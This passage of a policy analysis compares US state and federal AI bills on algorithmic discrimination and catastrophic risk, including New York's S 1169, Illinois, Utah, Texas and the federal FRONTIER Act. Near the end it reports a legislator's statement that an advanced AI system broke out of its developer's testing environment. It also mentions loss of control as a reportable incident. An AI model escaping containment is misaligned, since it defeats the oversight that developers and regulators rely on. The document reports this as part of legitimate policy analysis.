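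The rejected warehouse applicant would learn at the start of her application that software would help decide it. Within ten days the company would have to tell her that it had used the software and explain how to appeal. It would have 45 days to answer an appeal, or 90 in a complicated case. Even without an appeal, someone who understands the tool and can overrule it would have to conduct a "meaningful human review" of every consequential decision made with it, so 300 applicants would require 300 reviews. This may be the bill's most expensive clause, because employers buy ranking tools largely to avoid reading every application.

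The vendor would need an independent audit within six months of first offering the tool and every year after. The employer would need one within six months of deployment, another within a year of that, and then one every two years. Both would file the audits and reports on the system with the Department of Financial Services, which also houses the RAISE Act's new office.

These audits might not reveal whether the tool ranks Black applicants lower. The auditor must judge whether the company took reasonable care, but a satisfactory audit under *ISO 42001* also counts. This international standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for a system and how the organisation monitors its risks, but it does not regulate the system's outputs. A vendor with good procedures on paper could therefore pass without anyone calculating an impact ratio. The attorney general could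 write rules that make auditors look for discrimination, and those rules might matter more to fairness-oriented advocates than the audit requirement itself.

Another clause would treat developers as having an adequate programme for managing discrimination risks if they meet their duties under section 1422 of the state's General Business Law, which appears to be part of the RAISE Act, even though a frontier developer's safety framework need not mention discrimination.

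Gonzalez changed the bill considerably between its January 2026 hearing and the June vote:

| | At the January hearing | Passed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a decision | Five days ahead | At the start of the company's dealings with the person |
| Right to opt out of an automated decision | Yes | No |
| Private right of action | Yes | Removed from the main enforcement section |
| Reports on systems | A public repository | Filed with the state, with no duty to publish them |
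| Audit standard | None specified | ISO 42001 is enough |

The attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation from a developer and $10,000 from a deployer. When deciding whether to dismiss such a case, a court would presume that the company had broken the law unless the company rebutted this with clear and convincing evidence.

The bill may still allow some private lawsuits. It makes a failure to take reasonable care an unlawful practice under New York's Human Rights Law, which already lets victims of discrimination sue. An applicant could perhaps sue over discrimination, but not over a missing notice or audit.

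### Who wanted the bill, and who did not

Gonzalez (2026), in *Hearing Report*, gives the fullest record of the argument. She wrote it as the bill's sponsor, and it is more favorable to her side, but it details each witness's position.

Her supporters included two large unions, the Communications Workers of America and DC 37, which represents New York City workers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Consumer Federation of America, the state conference of the NAACP and S.T.O.P. also backed the bill. None of the main catastrophic-risk groups testified, but the sponsors of the frontier bill also worked on discrimination. Gounardes co-sponsored S 1169 and questioned witnesses at the hearing. Bores had his own bill on high-risk decision systems, A 768, which has no co-sponsors and has never left committee, according to PolicyRisk's *Enacts the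 "New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act"*.

Two cases from the hearing show why supporters wanted both notices and audits. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, described a hospital patient who lost her opioid prescription because a database had mixed up her records with her dog's and flagged her as likely to become addicted. A notice and an appeal could have fixed that error. Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP described software for a programme meant to help low-income communities find work. Because some applicants had been late to work, the software began to favour people who lived near the office, which screened out much of Queens and the Bronx. No individual record was wrong in that case, so finding the problem required comparing the people selected with the people the programme was meant to serve.

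The opponents included TechNet, the local technology group Tech:NYC, the Society for Human Resource Management, the Greater New York Hospital Association and the Partnership for New York City, which represents more than 300 firms. The hospitals feared that requiring five days' notice would disrupt care. Alex Peña of the Partnership said his members were most concerned about the private right of action.

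The Business Council of New York State's *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)* illustrates that fear with an example unrelated to AI. Two sisters who owned a Dairy Queen faced a $6 million suit for paying staff every two weeks instead of weekly. They settled for $450,000, of which $305,000 went to lawyers and fees, while workers paid on that schedule received less than $200 each. The example is a decent argument against large damages for technical violations but a weaker one against discrimination lawsuits.

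The dispute over audits was partly about whether anyone could perform them. Industry witnesses said that no mature profession of AI auditors existed. Danny Manimbo of the auditing firm Schellman replied that his firm already certified companies under ISO 42001, for $20,000 to $50,000 in the first year. Schellman would gain business from the bill, which later included the standard he recommended. Corinne Worthington of S.T.O.P. supported the bill but partly agreed with industry, because she thought no existing framework could show whether an algorithm passes or fails.

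The Business Council called Manimbo's price unreasonable for small firms. The June version partly addresses this objection by letting a company use an employee as its auditor if an outside audit would cost more than 1% of the company's market value. If an audit costs $50,000, firms worth less than $5 million don't need an outside auditor.

Industry witnesses also argued that existing discrimination law already covers AI and that any new rules should be national. Senator Michelle Hinchey called these positions contradictory, but someone can think existing laws are adequate and still prefer one new federal law to fifty state ones. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center gave a better answer, which was that people cannot use their existing rights if they do not know that software was involved.

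The two sides still agreed on some requirements. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance supported mandatory impact assessments and risk programmes for both developers and deployers, but opposed outside audits and private lawsuits. Peña also accepted that testing for discrimination before deployment is reasonable. A bill built on those concessions would resemble Colorado's 2024 law and would give fairness-oriented advocates more than Colorado has kept of that law.

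### Why the Assembly did not vote

S 1169 failed partly for lack of time. Its Assembly companion appeared only on 9 June 2025, three days before the Senate vote, while RAISE had already passed the Assembly. The Senate bill went to the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee and died there when the 2026 session opened.

Gonzalez amended the bill on 29 May 2026 and the Senate passed it on 3 June, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems*. The session ended two days later. SRC Law Offices' *2026 New York State Legislative Session Comes to an End* (2026) reports that late budget negotiations took up much of the session and that the legislature passed 759 bills, the fewest since 2020. BillTrack50's *NY A08884* still describes the Assembly companion as having a private right of action, and New York's chambers must pass identical text.

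But the Assembly found time for other AI bills that month, including the training data act, a ban on using personal data to set individual prices, and a requirement that newsrooms disclose their use of generative AI. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* describes a shift towards regulating particular uses of AI. S 1169 covers hiring, housing, lending, health care and other sectors, so each had a reason to ask the Assembly to wait. There is no public record of a leader refusing to bring the bill up, and it is hard to tell whether the Assembly ran out of time or chose not to act.

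The amendments did not increase support in the Senate either. Fifty-one senators voted for the bill in 2025, when it still contained the private right of action, and 48 voted for it without that provision, with 13 opposed.

Fairness-oriented advocates have had more success with rules for New York's own agencies. In December 2025, around the time she signed RAISE, Hochul signed another Gonzalez bill, which requires agencies to disclose their automated decision tools and assess their impact. Troutman Pepper Locke found no sign of a chapter amendment, although Hochul had insisted on narrowing the original law on the subject a year earlier. S 1169 exempts state and local government, so it would not have raised agencies' costs. In California, such costs gave opponents of AB 1018 one of their best arguments.

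Unions are also waiting for Hochul's decision on a bill that would make companies with more than 50 employees report each year how AI affects their hiring and staffing. In August, labour leaders and the bill's sponsors called on her to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

### The veto of accuracy warnings

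Another of Gonzalez's disclosure bills failed on 20 November 2026, when Hochul vetoed a requirement that generative AI systems warn users about inaccurate output. Gonzalez and Assembly member Clyde Vanel had introduced the bill after Meta's chatbot generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators, including both of them.

The warning would have cost AI companies little. Campbell notes that ChatGPT already displays one and that Grok puts it in the terms of service. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association, which are outside the AI industry, also lobbied Hochul against the requirement. A film studio would care about a law that put warnings on tools for making fiction, even though it has little interest in how a chatbot answers questions.

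Hochul called the bill an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that might violate free speech protections. A year earlier she had signed a law requiring advertisers to disclose computer-generated performers, so she does not object to every compulsory label. That law covers only advertisements, which are commercial speech, and has many exemptions. Vanel hopes to negotiate a new version of the bill in 2027. A warning limited to chatbots that answer factual questions would meet Hochul's main complaint.

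The near-unanimous vote did not protect the bill. It may even have meant that legislators had not yet heard from everyone the bill would affect.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's audits

Illinois's frontier bill, SB 315, passed much more easily than RAISE. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it throughout, and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The trade group TechNet continued to object to the annual audits.

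OpenAI calls the strategy behind its support "reverse federalism". Without waiting for Congress, states pass closely matching laws until companies face something like a national rule. Congress can then adopt the common text. Illinois legislators had a similar aim when they modelled SB 315 on the California and New York laws. Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass such a law themselves but that many of them "are captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

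This explains why the companies liked the rest of the bill, but the audits depart from the uniformity they wanted. The companies most likely accepted them because they are inexpensive and pose little risk. Even a $5 million audit would cost at most 1% of a covered company's annual revenue, and the auditor checks only whether the company followed a framework it wrote for itself. The requirement also doesn't start until 2028, and a federal law might replace it before then. Anthropic, which already invites outside evaluators, could expect to do well compared with less open rivals.

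TechNet represents more than 100 companies. Many of them will never train a frontier model, but they may still have reason to oppose audits of frontier models. If legislators came to see audits as normal, these companies could face audits of their hiring or lending software.

SB 315 largely follows Bores's New York law, and OpenAI's president helps fund the super PAC that targeted Bores. This makes OpenAI's position look less friendly. The president gives his own money, so his donations don't strictly contradict the company's policy, but legislators in other states may reasonably wonder whether to believe the policy or the donations.

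In New York, lobbyists used uniformity to weaken a stronger bill to California's level, whereas Illinois legislators started with the shared text and added audits. Catastrophic-risk advocates can use the Illinois approach again, adding one provision at a time, as long as each state copies the strongest existing law.

### Illinois's other route to a discrimination law

Illinois had already addressed AI discrimination in employment through House Bill 3773, which Pritzker signed in August 2024. The bill amended the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general law against discrimination. Since 1 January 2026, the act has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers also may not use postcodes as a proxy for such a group, and they must give notice that they use AI for these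 purposes.

The law requires no impact assessment, audit or report to the state. The Department of Human Rights, which already investigates discrimination complaints, enforces it and writes the rules on notices. People can also sue under the act's existing procedures. In effect, Illinois obtained the private right of action that business groups fought hard in New York, because that right was already part of a statute that had covered employers for decades.

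That is probably the main reason HB 3773 met less resistance than Colorado's law of the same year. Employers' lawyers already assumed that a biased test could get a company into legal trouble, whether a person or a program scored it. The bill also left out landlords, lenders, insurers and hospitals' treatment decisions, and it placed no duties on the developers who sell the software. Industry groups could not easily use their usual argument that existing discrimination law is enough, since HB 3773 mostly confirms that existing law applies.

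Illinois's effects test could cover the software in Thomas's example if an employer used it to hire. A filter that favours people who live near the office can exclude a protected group even if it does not use postcodes. This would be hard to detect, because the law would not require anyone to compare how Black and white applicants fared. The rejected warehouse applicant might learn that the company used AI, but she would have to file a complaint and hope that the department or a court made the company produce the data.

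## How do Republican-led states and the federal government treat the two agendas?

The three states with frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, all have Democratic governors and legislatures. In 2026, Republicans in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska sponsored bills with much of the same text. Committees approved all three bills without a no vote, but the bills failed. Republican-led states have been even less receptive to discrimination bills. Texas considered one like Colorado's 2024 act but instead passed a law that covers only intentional discrimination.

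### Frontier bills with a child protection plan

Republican interest in frontier bills began before 2026. In June 2025 Sarah Lightner, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety protocols and hire an outside auditor every year (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). The three bills of 2026 also covered the safety of children who use chatbots, a subject with more appeal to conservative legislators.

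| | Utah HB 286 | Tennessee HB 1898 / SB 2171 | Nebraska LB 1083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Doug Fiefia, Sen. Michael McKell | Deputy Speaker Jason Zachary, Sen. Ken Yager | Sens. Tanya Storer and Carolyn Bosn |
| Best result | House committee, without dissent | Full House, 94 to 0 | Committee, 7 to 0 |
| Outcome | No final vote | Died in a Senate committee | Postponed indefinitely on 17 April |

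Fiefia, a former sales manager at Google, wrote the bill that drew the most attention, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). It would have applied to developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Developers with at least $500 million in revenue would also have had to publish a safety framework (a "public safety plan" in the bill) covering the same ten subjects as California's SB 53. The maximum penalties would have matched New York's.

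Utah's bill defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the three state laws in force. A developer would have had to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. Under the existing laws, either event counts only if it results in death or injury.

The bill would also have required each large developer to publish a child protection plan if it had a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. The plan had to cover the risk that the chatbot would treat a child in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. This part of the bill covered any general-purpose model behind the chatbot, including models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That avoided some of the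 problems with computation thresholds, but only for companies that had trained at least one larger model.

Fiefia also used child safety to argue for publishing safety plans. In the House debate he described a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. According to Utah Public Radio (2026), he blamed a company for rushing out its product to beat a competitor and not following its own safety protocols. Legislators can want companies to keep their safety promises even if they doubt that AI will help anyone build a biological weapon.

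Encode and the Secure AI Project supported all three bills. They spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March, according to the Washington Examiner, and hired the same law firm there within days of each other. Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign in January, days before he introduced his bill. In Utah, Encode commissioned a poll and used the results in a mass texting campaign. In Tennessee, the two groups ran an organisation called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

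The Examiner presents this as a coordinated campaign, and the groups clearly did coordinate, but $50,000 does not explain a unanimous committee vote. In Nebraska, the supporters who testified included Mothers Against Media Addiction and the state attorney general's office (Nebraska Legislature, 2026).

### The White House and the three bills

On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's "AI Agenda", but doesn't name a provision or propose a change. According to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026), the memo was a sign that the administration was starting to intervene directly in the states.

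The exemption for child safety laws in President Trump's executive order of December 2025 only limits which state laws the administration would ask Congress to displace. It does not stop officials from lobbying against a bill. The memo still surprised people who had read the exemption more broadly, and the law firm Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) points out the tension between the memo and the order. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, publicly objected to the pressure, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

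Accounts differ on how the bill died. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the Senate. Utah Public Radio reports that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside, and that the House never took a final vote.

The timing suggests that the memo mattered, since the bill had passed its committee without opposition. But Utah's legislature was not otherwise eager to regulate AI. A separate bill on companion chatbots passed the House 68 to 1 and then fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he will join the state Senate in 2027. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not prevent him from winning, but primaries depend on many things, so the result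 is weak evidence of what voters think of frontier bills.

Supporters of Tennessee's bill tried to address federal objections before the final votes. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and legislators had incorporated its feedback. According to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026), amendments limited the child safety rules to chatbots with $25 million in annual revenue and a million monthly users. The amendments also exempted chatbots in video games and customer service, narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, and required companies to publish summaries instead of making full internal disclosures. The bill would have let state officials accept compliance with a comparable federal incident-reporting standard if Congress passed one.

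Doris had an interest in presenting the bill as acceptable to Washington, and it is unclear which amendments the White House wanted. The amendments did not save the bill. The Senate sent its version back to committee on 15 April, the day before the House passed the bill unanimously, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026).

Storer made Nebraska's frontier bill her priority bill for the session. It reached the full legislature in late March but got no further before the session ended (LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026)). The same legislature passed a chatbot safety act, which requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine if users could reasonably think otherwise. Legislators folded the act into a bill on agricultural data, according to Unicameral Update's *Banking Commerce and Insurance Session Review 2026* (2026). This points to a weakness in pairing catastrophic risk with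 child safety, because legislators who care mainly about children can pass a separate chatbot law and leave out the frontier rules.

Nebraska's discrimination bill did worse than its frontier bill. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act, modeled on Colorado's 2024 law, had a hearing in February 2025 but never left the Judiciary Committee, and it died on the same day as the frontier bill (LegiScan's *NE LB642* (2025)).

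### Texas and the question of intent

Among Republican-led legislatures, Texas's came closest to adopting Colorado's approach. In December 2024 Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced HB 1709. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers would also have had to complete impact assessments. Business groups and conservative policy organisations objected, and in March 2025 Capriglione replaced it with a much narrower bill, HB 149. Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 that June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

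HB 149 forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact alone does not demonstrate that intent. The act dropped the impact assessments. Its notice requirements apply mainly to government agencies and health care providers, which must tell people when they are interacting with AI, and private employers do not have to tell job applicants that software ranked them.

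The difference between intent and impact is central to discrimination law. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking practice that excludes one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Such a case has three steps:

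- The applicant shows that a particular practice excludes her group disproportionately.
- The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business.
- If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally useful practice with less discriminatory effect.

The warehouse company's ranking tool advanced Black applicants at two thirds the rate of white applicants, partly because it penalised gaps in employment. If there were enough applicants to rule out chance, that ratio could be the start of a disparate impact case under federal law, and the company would have to justify the penalty. Under HB 149, the Texas attorney general would also need evidence that someone meant to exclude Black applicants, such as an email from a manager who kept the penalty for that reason. Most bias in hiring software is probably unintended.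 A vendor trains the tool on past decisions, and the tool reproduces patterns in them that nobody chose.

The legal standard also affects companies' incentive to test their tools for disparities. A company with a duty of care has reason to measure selection rates, because it may have to show that it looked for problems. If only intent matters, a company that tests its tool, finds a disparity and keeps using the tool may look more culpable than one that never tested. HB 149 partly offsets this by giving a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own testing. The defence also covers violations found through an internal review, but only if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework.

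The act has one useful disclosure provision. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, outputs, performance measures and known limitations, though the company does not have to publish any of it. Job applicants in Texas can still bring disparate impact cases under federal employment law, but Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, so applicants may have to pay for the litigation themselves.

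### Why discrimination bills became a dispute about diversity

Finding disparate impact requires sorting people by race or sex and comparing the results, and correcting it requires a company to change a practice because of that comparison. Many conservatives think both steps focus on group outcomes instead of the treatment of individuals, which is part of what they oppose in diversity policy. The Justice Department made the same argument when it joined xAI's suit against Colorado.

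Dropping the warehouse tool's penalty for employment gaps would largely answer this objection, because the change would apply to every applicant. The choice is harder when a criterion predicts performance but also produces a disparity, because the company must decide how much accuracy to give up. Colorado's 2024 act left that decision to a standard of "reasonable care", which let critics describe the law as a demand for equal results.

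Frontier bills avoid this dispute because developers don't have to compare racial groups to comply. A Republican can sponsor one without taking a position on diversity policy. But the White House opposed Utah's frontier bill, so its objection to state AI regulation goes well beyond discrimination law.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

The first serious attempt to displace state AI laws would have affected both agendas. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into the budget bill. It would have restricted states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). It would have covered Colorado's act, frontier laws and probably AB 2013.

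Republicans had enough votes to pass the budget without Democrats, but they disagreed about the moratorium. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders that they could not support taking away states' power to protect their citizens. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but the deal collapsed after Steve Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Many senators switched sides once they knew the moratorium would lose, so the margin exaggerates the opposition to it.

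Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that effort also stalled, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones within 90 days. The order criticises Colorado's 2024 act by name, on the ground that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to produce false results. It also asks the Commerce Department to identify laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and opponents could argue that frontier and training data laws do this too.

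An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one put pressure on states through the threat of lawsuits and of losing federal broadband money. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the funding threat made Virginia's lawmakers hold back on AI bills, though the Commerce Department missed its deadline for the list.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal law. In it, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development, because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update. States also should not unduly burden lawful uses of AI, but they could keep general child protection laws and rules for their own agencies. The plan would clearly preempt frontier laws. Laws on automated decisions might survive in part, depending on what counts as an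 undue burden. AB 2013 would be at risk because it regulates developers.

Senator Blackburn released her own draft that month, with the stated aim of creating a single federal rulebook. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) thought that many state laws on bias audits and algorithmic accountability could still survive under its savings clause. According to Mondaq, the draft would also make companies keep records of how they use training data, so Congress might adopt a version of the states' demands on training data while leaving bias audits to the states.

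### The drafts by Obernolte and Trahan

The most developed federal proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026), Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

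Their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on 4 June 2026, would have copied most of the state frontier laws into federal law. Large developers would have had to publish frameworks and report incidents, and every six months a federally licensed auditor would have judged whether they were doing enough about catastrophic risk. These audits would have been much more demanding than those in Illinois, which check only whether a company follows its own framework. In exchange, the act would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

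The draft spared laws on the use of AI. Colorado's 2026 act would still have required the warehouse company to tell the rejected applicant about the ranking tool. It was less clear whether the vendor would still have had to give the company documentation on the tool's training data and limitations. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws do not separate development from deployment. Your AI Reference (2026), citing Roll Call, reports that Trahan's office listed AB 2013 among the laws the draft would displace.

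In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says its preemption clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate deployers, protect minors and apply their general laws, and state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. AB 2013 would probably survive, because it doesn't address catastrophic risk.

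Besides requiring disclosure, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. No state frontier law contains such a suspension power.

Senators were meanwhile discussing their own bill, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had stalled by 29 September.

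On 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that would let more protective state laws stand. Federal law would then set a minimum instead of a maximum. The bill's full text had not yet appeared, and she released the summary in her own name, so it does not show that Obernolte has agreed.

| Federal action | Frontier laws | Laws on automated decisions | Training data laws |
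|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, rejected in July 2025 | Displace | Displace | Probably displace |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Threaten with lawsuits and loss of funding | The same, with Colorado's act named | The same |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Displace | Spare in part | Probably displace |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Adopt most of their content, displace them for three years | Mostly spare | Displace AB 2013 |
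| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Adopt most of their content, displace them | Spare | Probably spare |
| Trahan's update, November 2026 | Adopt as a minimum, spare stricter ones | Apparently spare | Probably spare |

### The campaign against preemption

Both groups of advocates opposed the 2025 moratorium, because it would have stopped a hiring law in Colorado and a frontier law in New York. The alliance that defeated it was much wider than the two groups. Woolf describes it as including left-wing Democrats, union leaders, religious conservatives and populists such as Bannon.

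Many of them were defending only their own causes. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote an open letter against the moratorium because it threatened a child protection law that her legislature had just passed. According to Tech Policy Press, Blackburn argued that Congress should not stop states from protecting people until it had passed federal legislation such as the Kids Online Safety Act. The Republican governors wrote about the powers of states. They could all oppose the moratorium without approving of Colorado's discrimination law or believing in catastrophic risk.

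In a letter of 16 June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the Great American AI Act. Only three states had passed a full frontier law or were about to, so most signers were defending a power they might use later. They warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court against other state measures. Fairness-oriented advocates therefore have a reason to oppose even a clause written for frontier laws, because a company could argue that a rule on hiring software also regulates how developers build it.

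Advocacy groups from both camps opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supported the discrimination bills in California and New York, has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Its president, Brad Carson, said her draft would turn the floor for state legislation "into a federal ceiling" (Roll Call 2026). The same provision drew objections from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which worries about both present and existential harms (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing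 the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)).

This cooperation is easier than working together on a bill, because the advocates don't have to agree on what states should do with the power they keep. EPIC can defend a state's right to pass a frontier law without lobbying for one. The later drafts strain the alliance more than the moratorium did, since they would spare most discrimination laws and give catastrophe-oriented advocates strong federal rules, so one agenda could be traded for the other. LawAI's commentary, for example, describes the lack of a proper federal legal process for restricting dangerous models as a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible.

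Trahan's November change gave opponents of preemption much of what they had asked for in June. Their campaign may have contributed, but by then the Senate talks had stalled, the elections had passed, and she had less reason to accept a weaker deal.

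## Where do the two sets of demands conflict, and where do they help each other?

Both groups oppose preemption, but the state laws they want may still conflict. Two examples, both involving the same AI model from a large developer, help to test whether they do.

### A hiring tool that ranks one group lower

Suppose the vendor of the warehouse company's ranking tool built it by licensing a frontier model from the large developer and training that model further on clients' past hiring decisions. The tool ranks Black applicants lower than white ones.

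Under Colorado's 2026 act, a rejected applicant would get a letter and, on request, the name of the tool and its developer. The developer named would probably be the vendor, so she might never learn whose model the tool was built on. The letter also wouldn't show how other applicants fared. In New York City, a published audit might show a disparity between groups, if the employer had decided that the law covered its tool. Even then, nobody would have to tell the company that made the model. If the model was the cause, other vendors could keep building hiring tools on it.

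A training data law might help to explain the disparity. In a letter to House Democrats, the Leadership Conference (2026), a coalition of more than 240 civil rights organisations, described several sources of bias. For example, a screening system may learn to call applicants "qualified" only when they resemble past hires, who were mostly white, or it may have good data but give too much weight to a quality the job does not need. Under AB 2013, the developer would publish its usual broad summary, and the vendor might have to publish one too, because it modified the model. If the vendor named its clients' hiring records as a source, a researcher would have reason to suspect the first problem. The summary would not expose the second, because it does not cover how much weight the tool gives each quality.

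The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would reveal nothing about the disparity. They define catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so a tool could wrongly reject a million people without meeting the definition. The report that a developer publishes with a new model might help indirectly. It covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions, as does its counterpart in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If the developer advised against using the model to rank job applicants, the employer could learn this and ask the vendor to explain.

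### The same model in a cyberattack

Suppose a criminal uses the model to find an unknown flaw in a payroll company's software and write code to exploit it. The criminal steals the bank details of two million workers and stops their wages for a week, and the company loses $300 million. Singer and colleagues report that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws.

Laws on automated decisions don't apply to this theft, because nobody used software to decide anything about the workers. Ordinary data-breach laws would require the payroll company to tell them about the theft, but the company might not know that the thief had used AI. The developer's training data summary would have given little warning. It might mention public code, but nearly every large model is trained on that.

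Frontier laws would help more before the attack than after it. The framework would describe how the developer tests for dangerous cyber abilities, and the release report would summarise the results. Security researchers could then compare the tests with those of other companies. These documents vary in quality, though. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, complains that xAI's framework describes its practices only in "cursory and general terms", and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

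After the attack, the developer would probably have nothing to report in any of the three states, because a person directed the attack and the harm was below the thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a person's directing the attack would not rule out a report, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes giving someone help with a cyber weapon that is not otherwise publicly available. But the harm would still be too small, because the definition requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

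The federal bill is also broader because it counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). When Representative Erin Houchin and her colleagues introduced the bill, she said that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That event would probably count as a critical safety incident under the bill.

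In both examples, the most useful records stay inside a company. The employer has the rankings of all its applicants, and the developer has the logs of the criminal's requests. No state law would reliably get either set of records disclosed. The laws also don't connect the two problems, so an employer who stopped trusting the model after the cyberattack might not be able to tell whether its own hiring software contained it.

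### Eight points of contact

| Issue | What fairness-oriented advocates want | What catastrophe-oriented advocates want | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Unequal treatment of, or impact on, protected groups | Mass casualties or very large damage | Neither |
| Companies covered | Developers and many deployers | A few large developers | Conflict, if one bill covers both |
| Readers of the disclosure | The person affected, the public and officials | The public, with some reports for officials only | Neither |
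| Redaction | As little as possible | Enough to keep dangerous details secret | Conflict |
| Liability | Developers and deployers, with private lawsuits | Developers, now mainly through state penalties | Support in principle |
| Independent audits | Checks for discrimination | Checks of safety practices | Support |
| Incident reports | Discrimination that a company discovers | Accidents, loss of control and serious misuse | Neither so far |
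| Whistleblower protection | Employees who report discrimination | Employees who report catastrophic risks | Support |

The two definitions of harm need not conflict, since a company can follow separate laws on separate dangers. They would conflict if obeying a frontier law excused a company from its duties on discrimination. The New York AI Act comes close to this by treating compliance with what appear to be frontier duties as evidence of an adequate programme against discrimination.

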